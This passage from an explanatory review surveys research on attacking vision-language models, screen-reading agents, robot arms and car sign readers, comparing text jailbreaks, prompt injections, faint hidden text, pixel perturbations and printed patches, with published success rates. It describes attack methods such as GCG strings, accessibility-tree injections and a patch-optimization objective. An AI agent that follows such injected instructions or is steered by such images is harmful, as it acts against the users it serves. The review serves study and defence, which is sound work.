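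Natural text is very different from this, since each word depends heavily on the words around it. If ordinary prose averaged 4 bits of surprise per token under a good language model, instead of 16.6, ordinary texts of 1,000 tokens would make up about one in 10³⁸⁰⁰ of all possible ones. The objection about real images therefore applies here too, because we can conclude little about a set this small from a theorem about random strings.

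Robustness also requires the classes to be well separated, and texts with opposite meanings are often one word apart. Adding "not" to "approve the payment" reverses the correct response, so a classifier should not give the same output after every one-word change. A useful guarantee for text would have to cover only changes that preserve meaning, which are much harder to define than a limit on how much pixel values can change.

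### Finding an attack and hiding it

Attacks on text are harder to compute because tokens are discrete, with nothing halfway between two words. A white-box attacker can follow the gradient directly to damaging pixel values in an image. In text, the attacker can use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, and then has to test them. Fort typically used 300 gradient steps to attack vectors. To find eight replacement tokens, he tried the whole vocabulary at each position, which took about 400,000 trials.

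When an attacker has no access to gradients, finding errors can take longer by changing the image than by changing the prompt. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) looked for errors by trial and error, changing the prompt, the image or both, in 16 combinations of model and scene. In 10 of the 16, searching over images alone was significantly slower than searching over prompts alone.

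People can often spot a strange string of words, and an automatic filter can look for one too. Small pixel changes are easier to hide from people. In tests on models that match pictures with captions, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that defences applied to the text reduced attack success the most, while compressing the images or reducing their colour depth did little. But an attacker who controls both the text and the image can make the text less conspicuous. In 12 of the 16 combinations in *Search-Based Testing*, attacks that also changed the image needed significantly smaller edits to the prompt.

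Spotting odd text also requires someone to read it, and people often use agents to avoid reading everything themselves. An attack doesn't have to look odd either, because text can contain ordinary, persuasive instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 272,000 prompt injections that 464 people tried on AI agents in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply to the user also gave no sign of it. Most scenarios used text, but some used screenshots, since a model that can read words in a picture can also follow instructions there.

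A model's vulnerability to text attacks can depend heavily on where the text comes from. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly in chat but 3.77% of those hidden in content such as emails, web pages and files. The two tests used different attacks, so the 75-fold gap is only a rough guide to how much the source matters.

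### The same model attacked through text and images

The most direct comparisons use jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model comply with a request that it should refuse. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested text and image versions of the same basic attacks on six models. The attacks encoded a harmful request, replaced a revealing object or word, or turned the key idea into a riddle. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded, text version first and image version second. Except for the riddles, an attack counted as successful if any of five attempts worked.

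| Model | Code | Replaced object | Replaced word | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 39.6 / 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 67.9 / 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5 | 19.0 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 48.6 | not given / 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 24.5 / 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2 | 29.5 / 35.6 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 51.6 / 29.6 |
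| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4 | 39.0 / 41.1 | 39.0 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 38.4 |

The image version worked better in 11 of the 23 complete pairs and the text version in 12. Azulay and colleagues emphasize the result for Claude Haiku 4.5 on coded requests, where images had their largest lead, and conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to pictures. Several of the pairs fit that conclusion, but the table does not show that models are generally more vulnerable to images than to text. The riddles worked less well as pictures partly because the models misunderstood them, and that protection may disappear as models get better at interpreting images.

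These pictures were also legible, so the results do not measure how well a model withstands small pixel changes. *FORCE* (2025) comes closer because it compares gradient-optimized attacks on both text and images. It tested five open models with GCG, an automated search for token strings that cause a jailbreak, and with two methods that optimize an image.

| Model | Text attack (GCG) | Better of the two image attacks |
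|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 74% | 69% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 53% | 92% |
| Idefics3-8B | 34% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 13% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5% | 11% |

The results are again mixed. The text attack had an advantage on LLaVA because the researchers had optimized the attack strings on Mistral-7B, that version's language model. On Llama, the text attack did better without that advantage.

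An attack string can be much less effective when it is sent as an image instead of text. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), strings found by GCG succeeded against GPT-4o 76.4% of the time when sent as text but 4.9% when sent as images. For a Claude model, the rate fell from 59.4% to 11.4%. The rates for Mistral and Qwen models hardly changed. One possible reason for the drop is that GCG optimizes an exact sequence of tokens, which a model does not receive when it reads the string from an image.

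Misleading text can also make a model give wrong answers to questions about a video. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) put such text into the prompt, the soundtrack or the picture. On one set of questions, the text worked best in the prompt against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (76.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.6%), and in the picture against Gemini 3.7 Flash (56.7%).

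In *Search-Based Testing*, changing only the image was never significantly the best strategy. Changing both the image and the prompt scored best or tied for best in 11 of the 16 combinations, and changing only the prompt was best in the other five.

All these experiments compare text and image inputs to the same model, not a text-only model with a separate model that accepts images. Most models that accept images also accept text, so an attacker who can use both inputs can choose the weaker one or combine them. Adding image input can therefore give such an attacker more options, but it cannot remove any unless the extra training also makes the model more resistant to text attacks.

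Comparisons between complete agents are harder to interpret. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment but succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt in a screen-based one, without safeguards. The two environments differed in tasks and tools as well as in the form of the input.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether OpenAI's o1 models are harder to attack when they write out more intermediate reasoning before answering. On text tasks with an unambiguous right answer, such as arithmetic, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as reasoning got longer. The same happened in most settings when the researchers planted instructions in a web page the model had to read. Longer reasoning helped much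 less with requests where it was unclear what the model should refuse. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest.

The benefit for altered images was small. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 with vision on 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool different models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that attack success fell only from 46% to 39%. An attack designed against o1 would probably have succeeded more often.

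McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning cannot help much once the vision encoder has misrepresented the picture. In one example, an undefended model described an altered photograph of a water bird as a person swimming. Given only that description, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose "seashore" with or without extended reasoning. A model trained on adversarial images mentioned a black bird in its description, and from that description Claude named the right species with extended reasoning but not without it.

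Their measurements are consistent with this explanation. On the altered photographs, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 56.0% to 65.5% and from 62.0% to 73.0% for two models whose training had included attacked images. An undefended model of the same family improved from 38.0% to 44.5%. Two much larger undefended models, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 points and half a point respectively. With only 200 photographs, the difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 could easily be chance. Another experiment supports the explanation better because it changed only the vision encoder. The reasoning model InternVL 3.5 gained significantly from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after the researchers had adversarially trained its encoder.

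Even in text, the benefit of longer reasoning depends on what the attacker can see. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that longer reasoning can protect smaller open models, but found that it consistently made them less robust when the attacker had access to the intermediate steps. Reasoning may not always help agents either. VentureBeat reports that, with safeguards on, attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning enabled and never with it disabled, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

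## Experiments and incidents with screen-reading agents

An attacker can target a screen-reading agent with a pixel attack or a prompt injection. A pixel attack makes an invisible change to an image that causes the model to misread it. A prompt injection is an instruction placed on the screen, which the model reads correctly and follows. The theorems about input dimension apply only to pixel attacks, since even a perfect classifier would read an injected instruction correctly.

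### From screenshot to click

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical phone agent works. The agent takes a screenshot, often draws numbered boxes around the buttons and text fields, and sends the image to a vision-language model with the user's task. The model returns an action such as "tap element 3". Software converts that into touch coordinates, and the agent captures the new screen and starts again.

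Software usually resizes the screenshot before the vision encoder converts it into image tokens. In the open model Qwen3-VL, each token covers a 32-by-32-pixel square, so a full-HD screenshot would become about 2,000 tokens without resizing.

An agent may also receive the screen as text, taken from the page's code, from a program that lists the visible buttons, or from Android's accessibility tree, which exists to help blind users. The agent could in principle check the picture against this text, but an attacker may be able to write to the text too. *Not an A11y* (2026) includes an attack in which an app shows the user harmless content and puts a malicious instruction only in the accessibility tree.

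An attacker rarely controls the whole screen. A seller controls a product photo and its description, and an advertiser controls one banner. But even 5% of a full-HD screenshot contains about 311,000 numbers, twice as many as a whole 224×224 colour image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved a rule for random subspaces that implies an attacker limited to 5% of the dimensions needs a change only about 4.5 times as large, in Euclidean norm, as an attacker who can change every pixel. This figure is only a rough guide, because one picture in a fixed place is not a random subspace. Changes in the task and the rest of the screen are a bigger problem for the attacker than the limited area.

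### Pixel attacks on web agents

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes 200 attack tasks on test versions of a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site who could change each pixel value in one image by up to 16/256, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The image covered less than 5% of the pixels the agent saw. In some tasks, the attacker tried to make the agent believe something false about an item, such as its colour or price. In others, the attacker tried to make it add the item to the shopping cart or leave a comment.

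Success depended heavily on what the attacker knew. Some web agents use a small open model, called a captioner, to describe each picture for the main model. An attacker who knew the captioner's parameters hijacked agents running on GPT-4V in up to 67% of tasks and agents running on GPT-4o in 31%. In the GPT-4o tests, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's message, so the main model usually did not follow it.

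These figures mix the two kinds of attack. The pixel change fools only the captioner, which then gives the main model a misleading sentence, much as a prompt injection would. When Wu and colleagues wrote the attacker's text directly into the listing, they succeeded against GPT-4o 40% of the time.

Without a known captioner, the attacker had to design the change on versions of CLIP without knowing whether it would also work on GPT-4o. It worked in 10% of tasks when GPT-4o saw only the screenshot, and in 19% when GPT-4o first wrote a caption for each picture. In a separate simulation, enlarging the altered picture from a sixteenth to half of the screenshot's size raised the success rate from 29% to 55%. Those rates fell to 13% and 38% when other text on the screen described the original picture.

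All the rates on the 200 tasks apply only when the agent encounters the altered picture, because each test began on the page that contained it. A real attacker would also have to get the picture in front of the agent.

Adding a second model to check the agent's work had mixed effects. The success rate of the captioner attack fell from 31% to 25% when the checker received a caption unaffected by the attack. The rate rose to 36% when the attack also reached the checker, because the checker sometimes rejected correct actions and recommended the attacker's goal instead.

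### Pixel attacks on desktop agents

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered a patch covering about one-seventh of a Windows screen, either in the desktop background or in a picture in a social media post. They designed one version to make the agent fill the computer's memory with junk and the other to make it open a pornographic website. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent's output exactly matched the attacker's chosen program. The attacker knew the parameters of the agent's model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

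A patch designed for a single task and a single screen always worked on that pair. It also worked 31–100% of the time when the user's task was different, but never when the rest of the screen was different. Aichberger and colleagues then designed patches on 12 tasks and 12 screens each. These succeeded on 75–100% of attempts with new tasks and new screens. The success rate was 24–98% with a different program for listing the buttons, and 38–67% when the agent reached the post containing the patch in the middle of a longer task, on a new screen.

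On the new screens, desktop icons moved and other posts changed, but the patch stayed at the centre of the desktop or in the first post of the feed. A patch designed jointly for three versions of Llama 3.2 worked on them more than 90% of the time, but it failed on a fourth version from the same family.

### A product picture that attracts the agent's attention

A seller cannot choose where a shop displays a product, so attacks that aim for a click at fixed coordinates do not work. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, avoided this problem by targeting the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Their altered picture draws attention away from competing products wherever the picture appears on the page.

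They tested 40 product pictures in a mock shop where the agent had to choose one of five products of the same kind. The invisible changes to the pictures had a budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent chose the attacker's product, averaged over five versions of its instructions. In the last column, the picture carried the visible words "Choose this product" instead of an invisible change.

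| Model | No attack | Invisible change | Visible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.3% | 88.7% | 40.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 22.9% | 79.3% | 41.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 19.0% | 97.7% | 22.6% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 20.8% | 69.1% | 38.0% |
| Average | 20.7% | 83.7% | 35.5% |

The invisible pixel change worked more than twice as often as the text. The comparison favours the pixel attack, which used thousands of optimization steps on the tested model, while the text was one plain, untuned sentence. An attack that aimed for a particular written answer succeeded 61.1% of the time under the same budget.

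The agent's choice was also easy to influence in the shop because the shop showed no prices and every product on the page was an acceptable answer. On a mock accommodation site whose eight listings showed ratings and prices, the average fell to 50.5%, compared with 11.2% without an attack. Results there ranged from 25.5% for GLM-4.6V to 89.4% for Qwen3-VL.

Seip and Hein argue that filters would miss this attack because buying an ordinary product looks like normal behaviour. Asking the model to reconsider its answer reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 66.6% with one version of the instructions, but hardly changed the rate on GLM-4.6V.

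### Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

Companies often build agents by fine-tuning an open model. Seip and Hein took images designed to attack the original Qwen3-VL or GLM-4.6V and tested them on four models fine-tuned from these. The images worked almost as well on three of the four. On the fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, the success rate dropped to between 35% and 58%, still well above the 20% expected without an attack. A seller could therefore attack an agent without access to its parameters if its developer built it from a public model.

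The attack had almost no effect on two proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. The earlier CLIP method of Wu and colleagues also failed against the four open models in the table, where agents chose the target 19.7% of the time, slightly less than with no attack.

These failures do not show that proprietary models are robust. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, three commercial models mistook an altered panda for a dog, so changes designed on other models can mislead them. An agent sees such a picture as a small part of a screenshot, and the simulation by Wu and colleagues suggests that this alone weakens an attack considerably. Seip and Hein also designed their pictures around the attention of three open models, and a proprietary model's attention may be arranged quite differently. An attack that used the proprietary model's own gradients would be a much harder test.

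None of the three studies tried adversarial training, which Seip and Hein recommend to developers of open models. The experiments therefore show that current training leaves these agents open to pixel attacks, but not whether a better-trained agent could resist them. Without that kind of evidence, we can't say that the impossibility theorems explain why these attacks succeed.

### Text too faint for the user to see

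In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can read words that a phone's user is unlikely to notice. They laid a nearly transparent line of text over the screen at opacities from 2% to 20% and asked six models to read it, 20 times at each level. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V never failed. Qwen3-VL-Plus missed the text once, at 2% opacity. AutoGLM-Phone, a small model for phone agents, had the weakest result but still read the text 18 times out of 20 at 2% opacity. The team cites earlier research that found people generally cannot detect text below about 5% opacity.

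At 2% opacity, black text on a white background changes a pixel by only about 5 of the 255 steps. At 3% the change is about 8 steps, the usual ℓ∞ limit for pixel attacks. Faint text works differently from a pixel attack, because the model correctly reads words that are in the image but too faint for the user to see. The attacker needs no gradient and no knowledge of the model.

A model whose output never changed under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 would also be unaffected by injected instructions at 3% opacity, since it would have to give the same output with the text as without it. This robustness would not guarantee protection against text at 5% opacity, where the change is 13/255, or against ordinary legible text.

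Zhang and colleagues tested only whether models could read the faint hidden text, which was "This is a line of text". They deliberately did not study how to write an instruction that a model will follow. Their claim that a malicious app can hijack an agent's actions relies on combining the faint text with an effective prompt injection.

The agents did take harmful actions in another experiment. When a malicious app covered the login page of WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app, with a copy, all five agents typed the user's credentials into the copy in every trial. The copy was neither a pixel attack nor an injected instruction, and a person might well have made the same mistake.

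These attacks work only if the user has already installed a malicious app, and the faint text and the false login page also require special permissions. An attacker who posts instructions publicly needs no installed app or special permissions. *MIRAGE* (2026) studies instructions placed in user-generated content, which reach a phone agent when it takes a screenshot of the page.

### How often injected instructions succeed

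Developers have started to publish success rates for prompt injection, but few of the figures isolate agents that work from screenshots. VentureBeat reports such figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, it had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have succeeded at least once 86% of the time. The actual success rate rose much more slowly with repeated attempts, so some situations must be far easier to attack than others. About a fifth resisted all 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the success rate, but an attacker who could keep trying still succeeded more than half the time.

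Newer models resist attacks much better on the published tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as better at computer use than Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2% on similar scenarios. Browser agents may also receive the page as text as well as pictures, so the browser result may not reflect resistance to visual attacks alone.

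*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside content, so hidden attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time. TechRepublic reported a corresponding rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two tests were comparable, the success rate of hidden attacks fell by about a quarter. OpenAI also describes its larger model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

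All these rates concern injected instructions. A model could have a rate of zero on every test and still choose the wrong product because of an invisible change to the product's photo.

### Small print limits what blurring can do

Averaging blocks of pixels can make text on a screen illegible, which limits its use as a defence against pixel attacks. A capital E needs at least five rows of pixels, for its three bars and the two gaps between them. A letter 10 pixels high still has five rows after averaging 2 × 2 blocks, but becomes illegible after averaging 4 × 4 blocks. Shrinking a full-HD screenshot to a width of 224 pixels reduces every letter more than eightfold.

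If an agent misreads a price or a file name as a result, it can do damage even without an attacker. Developers have instead been moving towards finer detail. The review *Claude Opus 4.5* mentions a tool that lets the model request an enlarged view of part of the screen. Enlarging a region may also help an attacker, since a picture that filled more of the model's view was easier to exploit in the simulation by Wu and colleagues.

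Attackers can also prepare for a loss of image detail. Wu and colleagues found that their CLIP attack worked only if they designed the change at a low resolution of 180 pixels. Aichberger and colleagues designed their patches to account for the agent's own resizing. In Seip and Hein's experiments, blurring and JPEG compression substantially reduced the attack's success, but including the compression in the attack's design recovered much of the loss.

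Averaging is no better at removing injected text. A faint letter keeps its full contrast if its strokes are wider than the blocks, so an attacker can use large letters, and genuine small print disappears first. A filter that erased very low contrasts would be more selective, because few designers make real text that faint. It would force the attacker to use text that a person could see, but this helps only if someone is watching the screen.

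### What has happened outside the laboratory

Screen-reading agents have been on sale for about two years. According to Fortune (2026), they began with a test version from Anthropic in 2024, followed by a system from Perplexity in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI in September.

Attacks on real products have used injected instructions. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could give an attacker control of a computer operated by Claude (cited by Aichberger and colleagues). Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions to extract data without any action by the user. Both were demonstrations, and EchoLeak did not involve screenshots. Cross also reports IBM's estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. This suggests that criminals use the method too, but the estimate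 is not specific to screen-reading agents.

There appears to be no public record of a pixel attack on a screen-reading agent outside an experiment. Attackers have little reason to use one while written instructions work, since a sentence takes almost no effort to write and can be tried on any model. A pixel attack requires a copy of the model or a closely related one, and Aichberger and colleagues needed between 20,000 and 74,000 optimization steps for the patches that worked on new screens. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a user whose agent bought a slightly worse pair of shoes would have no reason to suspect the product photo.

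When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", and The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that a complete solution may never come. Aichberger and colleagues calculate that if screen-reading agents became as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, even an attack that worked once in a million attempts could compromise hundreds of computers.

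## Experiments and road records with robots and vehicles

An attacker usually has to change something in front of a robot's or car's camera, such as a sign or a tabletop, because they can rarely edit the image data directly. The light, the viewing angle and the camera's own processing then alter how that change appears in the image.

### Why physical attacks are usually visible

Experiments on small photographs usually limit the change in each pixel value to 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. A printer cannot reliably reproduce differences that small, and a passing cloud changes the picture by much more. Most physical attackers therefore print a patch, a visible pattern in which each point may have any colour. People may notice the patch without suspecting anything, since stickers and labels are common in streets and kitchens.

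The theorem closest to a patch attack is Shafahi and colleagues' result for an attacker who changes a few values by any amount. It requires the attacker to be able to change 893 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and a patch of 42 by 42 pixels contains 5,292. But the theorem assumes that images are spread evenly through the cube and that the attacker can choose which values to change, while a patch's values are all in one place.

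Distance also limits the attacker. If a car's camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a stop sign 75 cm across is about 125 pixels wide at 10 metres and 25 at 50 metres. Stickers on the sign can influence at most 47,000 pixel values at 10 metres and 1,900 at 50 metres, where details smaller than 3 cm blur away.

To survive such variation, an attacker designs the patch on many simulated views at once. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, search for the patch p that maximizes

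the average of D(h(C(s, p, ξ)), h(s)).

Here s is a scene and ξ is a random choice of rotation, brightness and contrast. C draws the patch in perspective into the images from two cameras, one watching the scene and one on the robot's wrist, and leaves out any part that lies behind an object. The robot's network computes its next movements from a set of internal values, h, and D measures how far the patch moves those values. Because the calculation is differentiable, the attacker can follow the gradient from those values back to the colours on the patch.

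The patch is a grid of 50 by 50 coloured cells, so the attacker chooses 7,500 numbers regardless of how many pixels the cameras have, though a sharper camera may reveal more of the pattern.

### What changes over time

Ten seconds of video at 20 frames per second and 224 by 224 pixels contain about 30 million numbers. An attacker who had broken into the camera feed could change all of them. A printed patch gives the attacker far less freedom, because the same few thousand colours have to work in every frame as the view changes. The system also has 200 frames in which to recognise the scene correctly.

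When a robot acts on a perception error, its later perceptions can get worse. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) describe a robot arm whose model outputs seven numbers at each step: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The model chooses each position and rotation value from 256 bins, and picking the neighbouring bin changes the movement by only about 0.007 on the control scale. One such error hardly matters, but if an adversarial patch causes it at every step, the errors add up, and the arm soon sees the scene from a position it would never have reached without the patch. A robot that still perceives its surroundings correctly can notice the drift and steer back, but one that is looking at the patch may not.

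Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested how much of a task an attacker needs to watch. They designed each patch from the first few frames and then left it unchanged. They attacked OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. On the longest tasks, which may take up to 520 steps, the attack succeeded 71.0% of the time after 10 observed frames and 89.1% after 40. On tasks about spatial relations, the rates were 33.4% and 72.4%, respectively. The attacker could use information from inside the model, including its attention.

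### Simulated robots

The table shows how often simulated robots failed LIBERO tasks, averaged over the same four task groups. FastWAM and LaWAM are world action models, which combine choosing movements with predicting how the scene will develop.

| Attack | Model | No patch | Random or harmless patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taowen Wang and colleagues, gradients from a related model | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 28.3% | 100% |
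| Han and colleagues, with gradients | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 100% |
| Han and colleagues, without gradients | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% |
| Han and colleagues, without gradients | π₀-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues, with gradients | FastWAM | 4.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, designed on FastWAM | LaWAM | 1.0% | 7.8% | 63.3% |

On FastWAM, a random pattern in the same place as the optimized patch accounts for more than half of the increase in failures, so much of the problem is that an unfamiliar object confuses the robot. On LaWAM, a random pattern accounts for only about a ninth of the increase. Most of the increase there is due to how the patch was optimized, although its designers never used LaWAM's parameters or responses.

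The patches also differ in how conspicuous they are. Liu and colleagues place a square 25 cm wide under an object on the table. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use an image generator to keep their patches looking like ordinary pictures. When they had access to the model's gradients, their attack caused failure 77% of the time with a patch covering 2% of the image and 99% with one covering 5%. Without gradients, they test patches on the model and observe how its predicted movements change. The full search takes 204,800 queries, which is practical for someone with a copy of the robot's software but hardly for someone who can only show patches to the physical robot. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a patterned ball 3 cm across lowered the success rates of two robot models by 31.2% to 39.9% on average.

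In most of these figures, any failed task counts as a successful attack, whether the robot froze, dropped a cup or moved exactly as the attacker wished. In one version of their attack, Taowen Wang and colleagues tried to hold chosen parts of the movement at zero. Blocking movement along the first axis made 99.5% of tasks fail, but blocking rotation about that axis made only 67.6% fail, since many tasks do not need that rotation. Han and colleagues also chose the robot's movement in advance, either standing still or moving forward. Making the robot stand still is an easy goal for an attacker who only wants the task to fail, but standing still is often the least dangerous thing a robot arm can do.

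The attack by Liu and colleagues lets the attacker choose which object the robot will mishandle. The attacker can change the target by moving the same patch from under one object to under another, without optimizing the patch again. This gives the attacker more control than causing random failures, but it does not make the robot carry out a different task of the attacker's choosing.

Taowen Wang and colleagues report that some of the patches look strikingly like the joints of a robot arm. They suspect that the model has learned to rely on the arm's appearance in its training videos, which show few kinds of robot from few camera positions. If so, more varied training might remove part of the weakness without changing the input dimension.

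### Printed patches and real robot arms

Taowen Wang and colleagues and Han and colleagues both tested a "physical" setting in a simulator. They call it physical because they designed the patch on a model trained with recordings of real robots. In that setting, Han and colleagues' gradient-free attack caused failure 79.3% of the time instead of 86.0%.

Both teams also tested their attacks on real robot arms. Taowen Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects and report an attack success rate just above 43%, compared with 100% in simulation. In their main results, they give no failure rate for the arm without the patch, so the patch may have caused fewer failures than that figure suggests. Han and colleagues asked an arm to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they placed the printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it and stopped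 again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the behaviour, but the test covered only one task, and they report no success rate.

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues report that their method also significantly reduced task success on real robots. A patch designed from the opening frames alone can therefore work outside a simulator.

A robot arm on a bench is an easier target than a moving car. The arms in the 2024 tests and in the bread experiment each had one camera in a fixed position, so a patch on the table appeared at roughly the same size and angle throughout. A car approaches a sign from far away, at speed and in any weather, so the sign's apparent size and angle change as the car gets closer.

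### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The best-known early attack on traffic signs is RP2, from 2018, which used stickers to make research networks miss a stop sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool the sign reader of a commercial car in real driving. Neither demonstration showed how many cars on sale had the same weakness.

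Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sticker attacks on traffic sign recognition in four popular car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They rebuilt RP2 and two later attacks that hide a sign from the camera, and designed a version of each attack on each of two public neural networks. They then printed the stickers and drove past the signs on an empty rooftop car park. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed-limit signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack, network, sign and car, and the team tested each one three times.

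The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both on the same car's stop-sign reader, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks moved from one research network to another.

Part of the explanation is that some of the cars remember a sign after they have read it. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could read it, but has to succeed only once to plant a false sign.

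Suppose the car gets m separate chances to read the sign, and the attack works with probability x on each. Then

- a hidden sign stays hidden with probability xᵐ;
- a false sign registers with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 50% and m = 5, the first probability is 3.1% and the second is 96.9%. An experimenter who averaged over the five chances would report 50% for both.

RP2's stickers worked better at long range than up close when Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested them outdoors on the research network the attack was designed for. The stickers hid the stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10.0% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%. After allowing for a car's memory, the researchers estimated a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach.

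The formula treats the chances as independent, which they often are not. If a sticker always works or always fails on a particular camera, memory makes no difference. Memory also doesn't explain the differences between the cars, since the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. A simpler possibility is that most commercial networks differ too much from the public ones the team used to design the stickers.

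The test probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, which took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph it would take less than four. If an attack had an independent 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would keep the sign hidden for all 22 seconds less than 1% of the time, and for four seconds about 41% of the time. Each combination was also tested only three times, and an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three.

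Nobody in this test tried to make the commercial cars detect a sign that wasn't there, although the team's own analysis implies that this is easier than hiding one. The team tested one of the three methods for both purposes on research networks. They estimated that an attacker without access to the target network could use it to hide a sign from a car with memory 12.4% of the time and to plant a false one 64.2% of the time. The 6.67% figure is therefore good evidence that old hiding attacks seldom transfer to commercial cars, but weak evidence about attacks in general. An attacker who had extracted the software from one of these cars could also design stickers against that software directly.

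These systems assist a human driver, and the team judged success by whether the car displayed the right sign. A driver watching the road can ignore a wrong display, but the same error could matter much more in a car without a driver.

### What Waymo's crash record can show

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, covered about 50 million of the earlier miles. The study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 81% fewer injury crashes.

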